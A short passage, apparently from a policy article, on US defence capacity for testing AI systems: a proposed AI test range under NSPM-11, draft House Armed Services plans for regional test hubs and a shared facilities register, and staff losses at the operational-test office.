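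All of this needs people, computers and test ranges. NSPM-11 proposes an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and a draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create regional test hubs and a central register of facilities that the services could share. These would ease the shortage of places to test, but the hubs would still need specialists who can design attacks and judge the results. The operational-test office has lost about half of its civilian posts.
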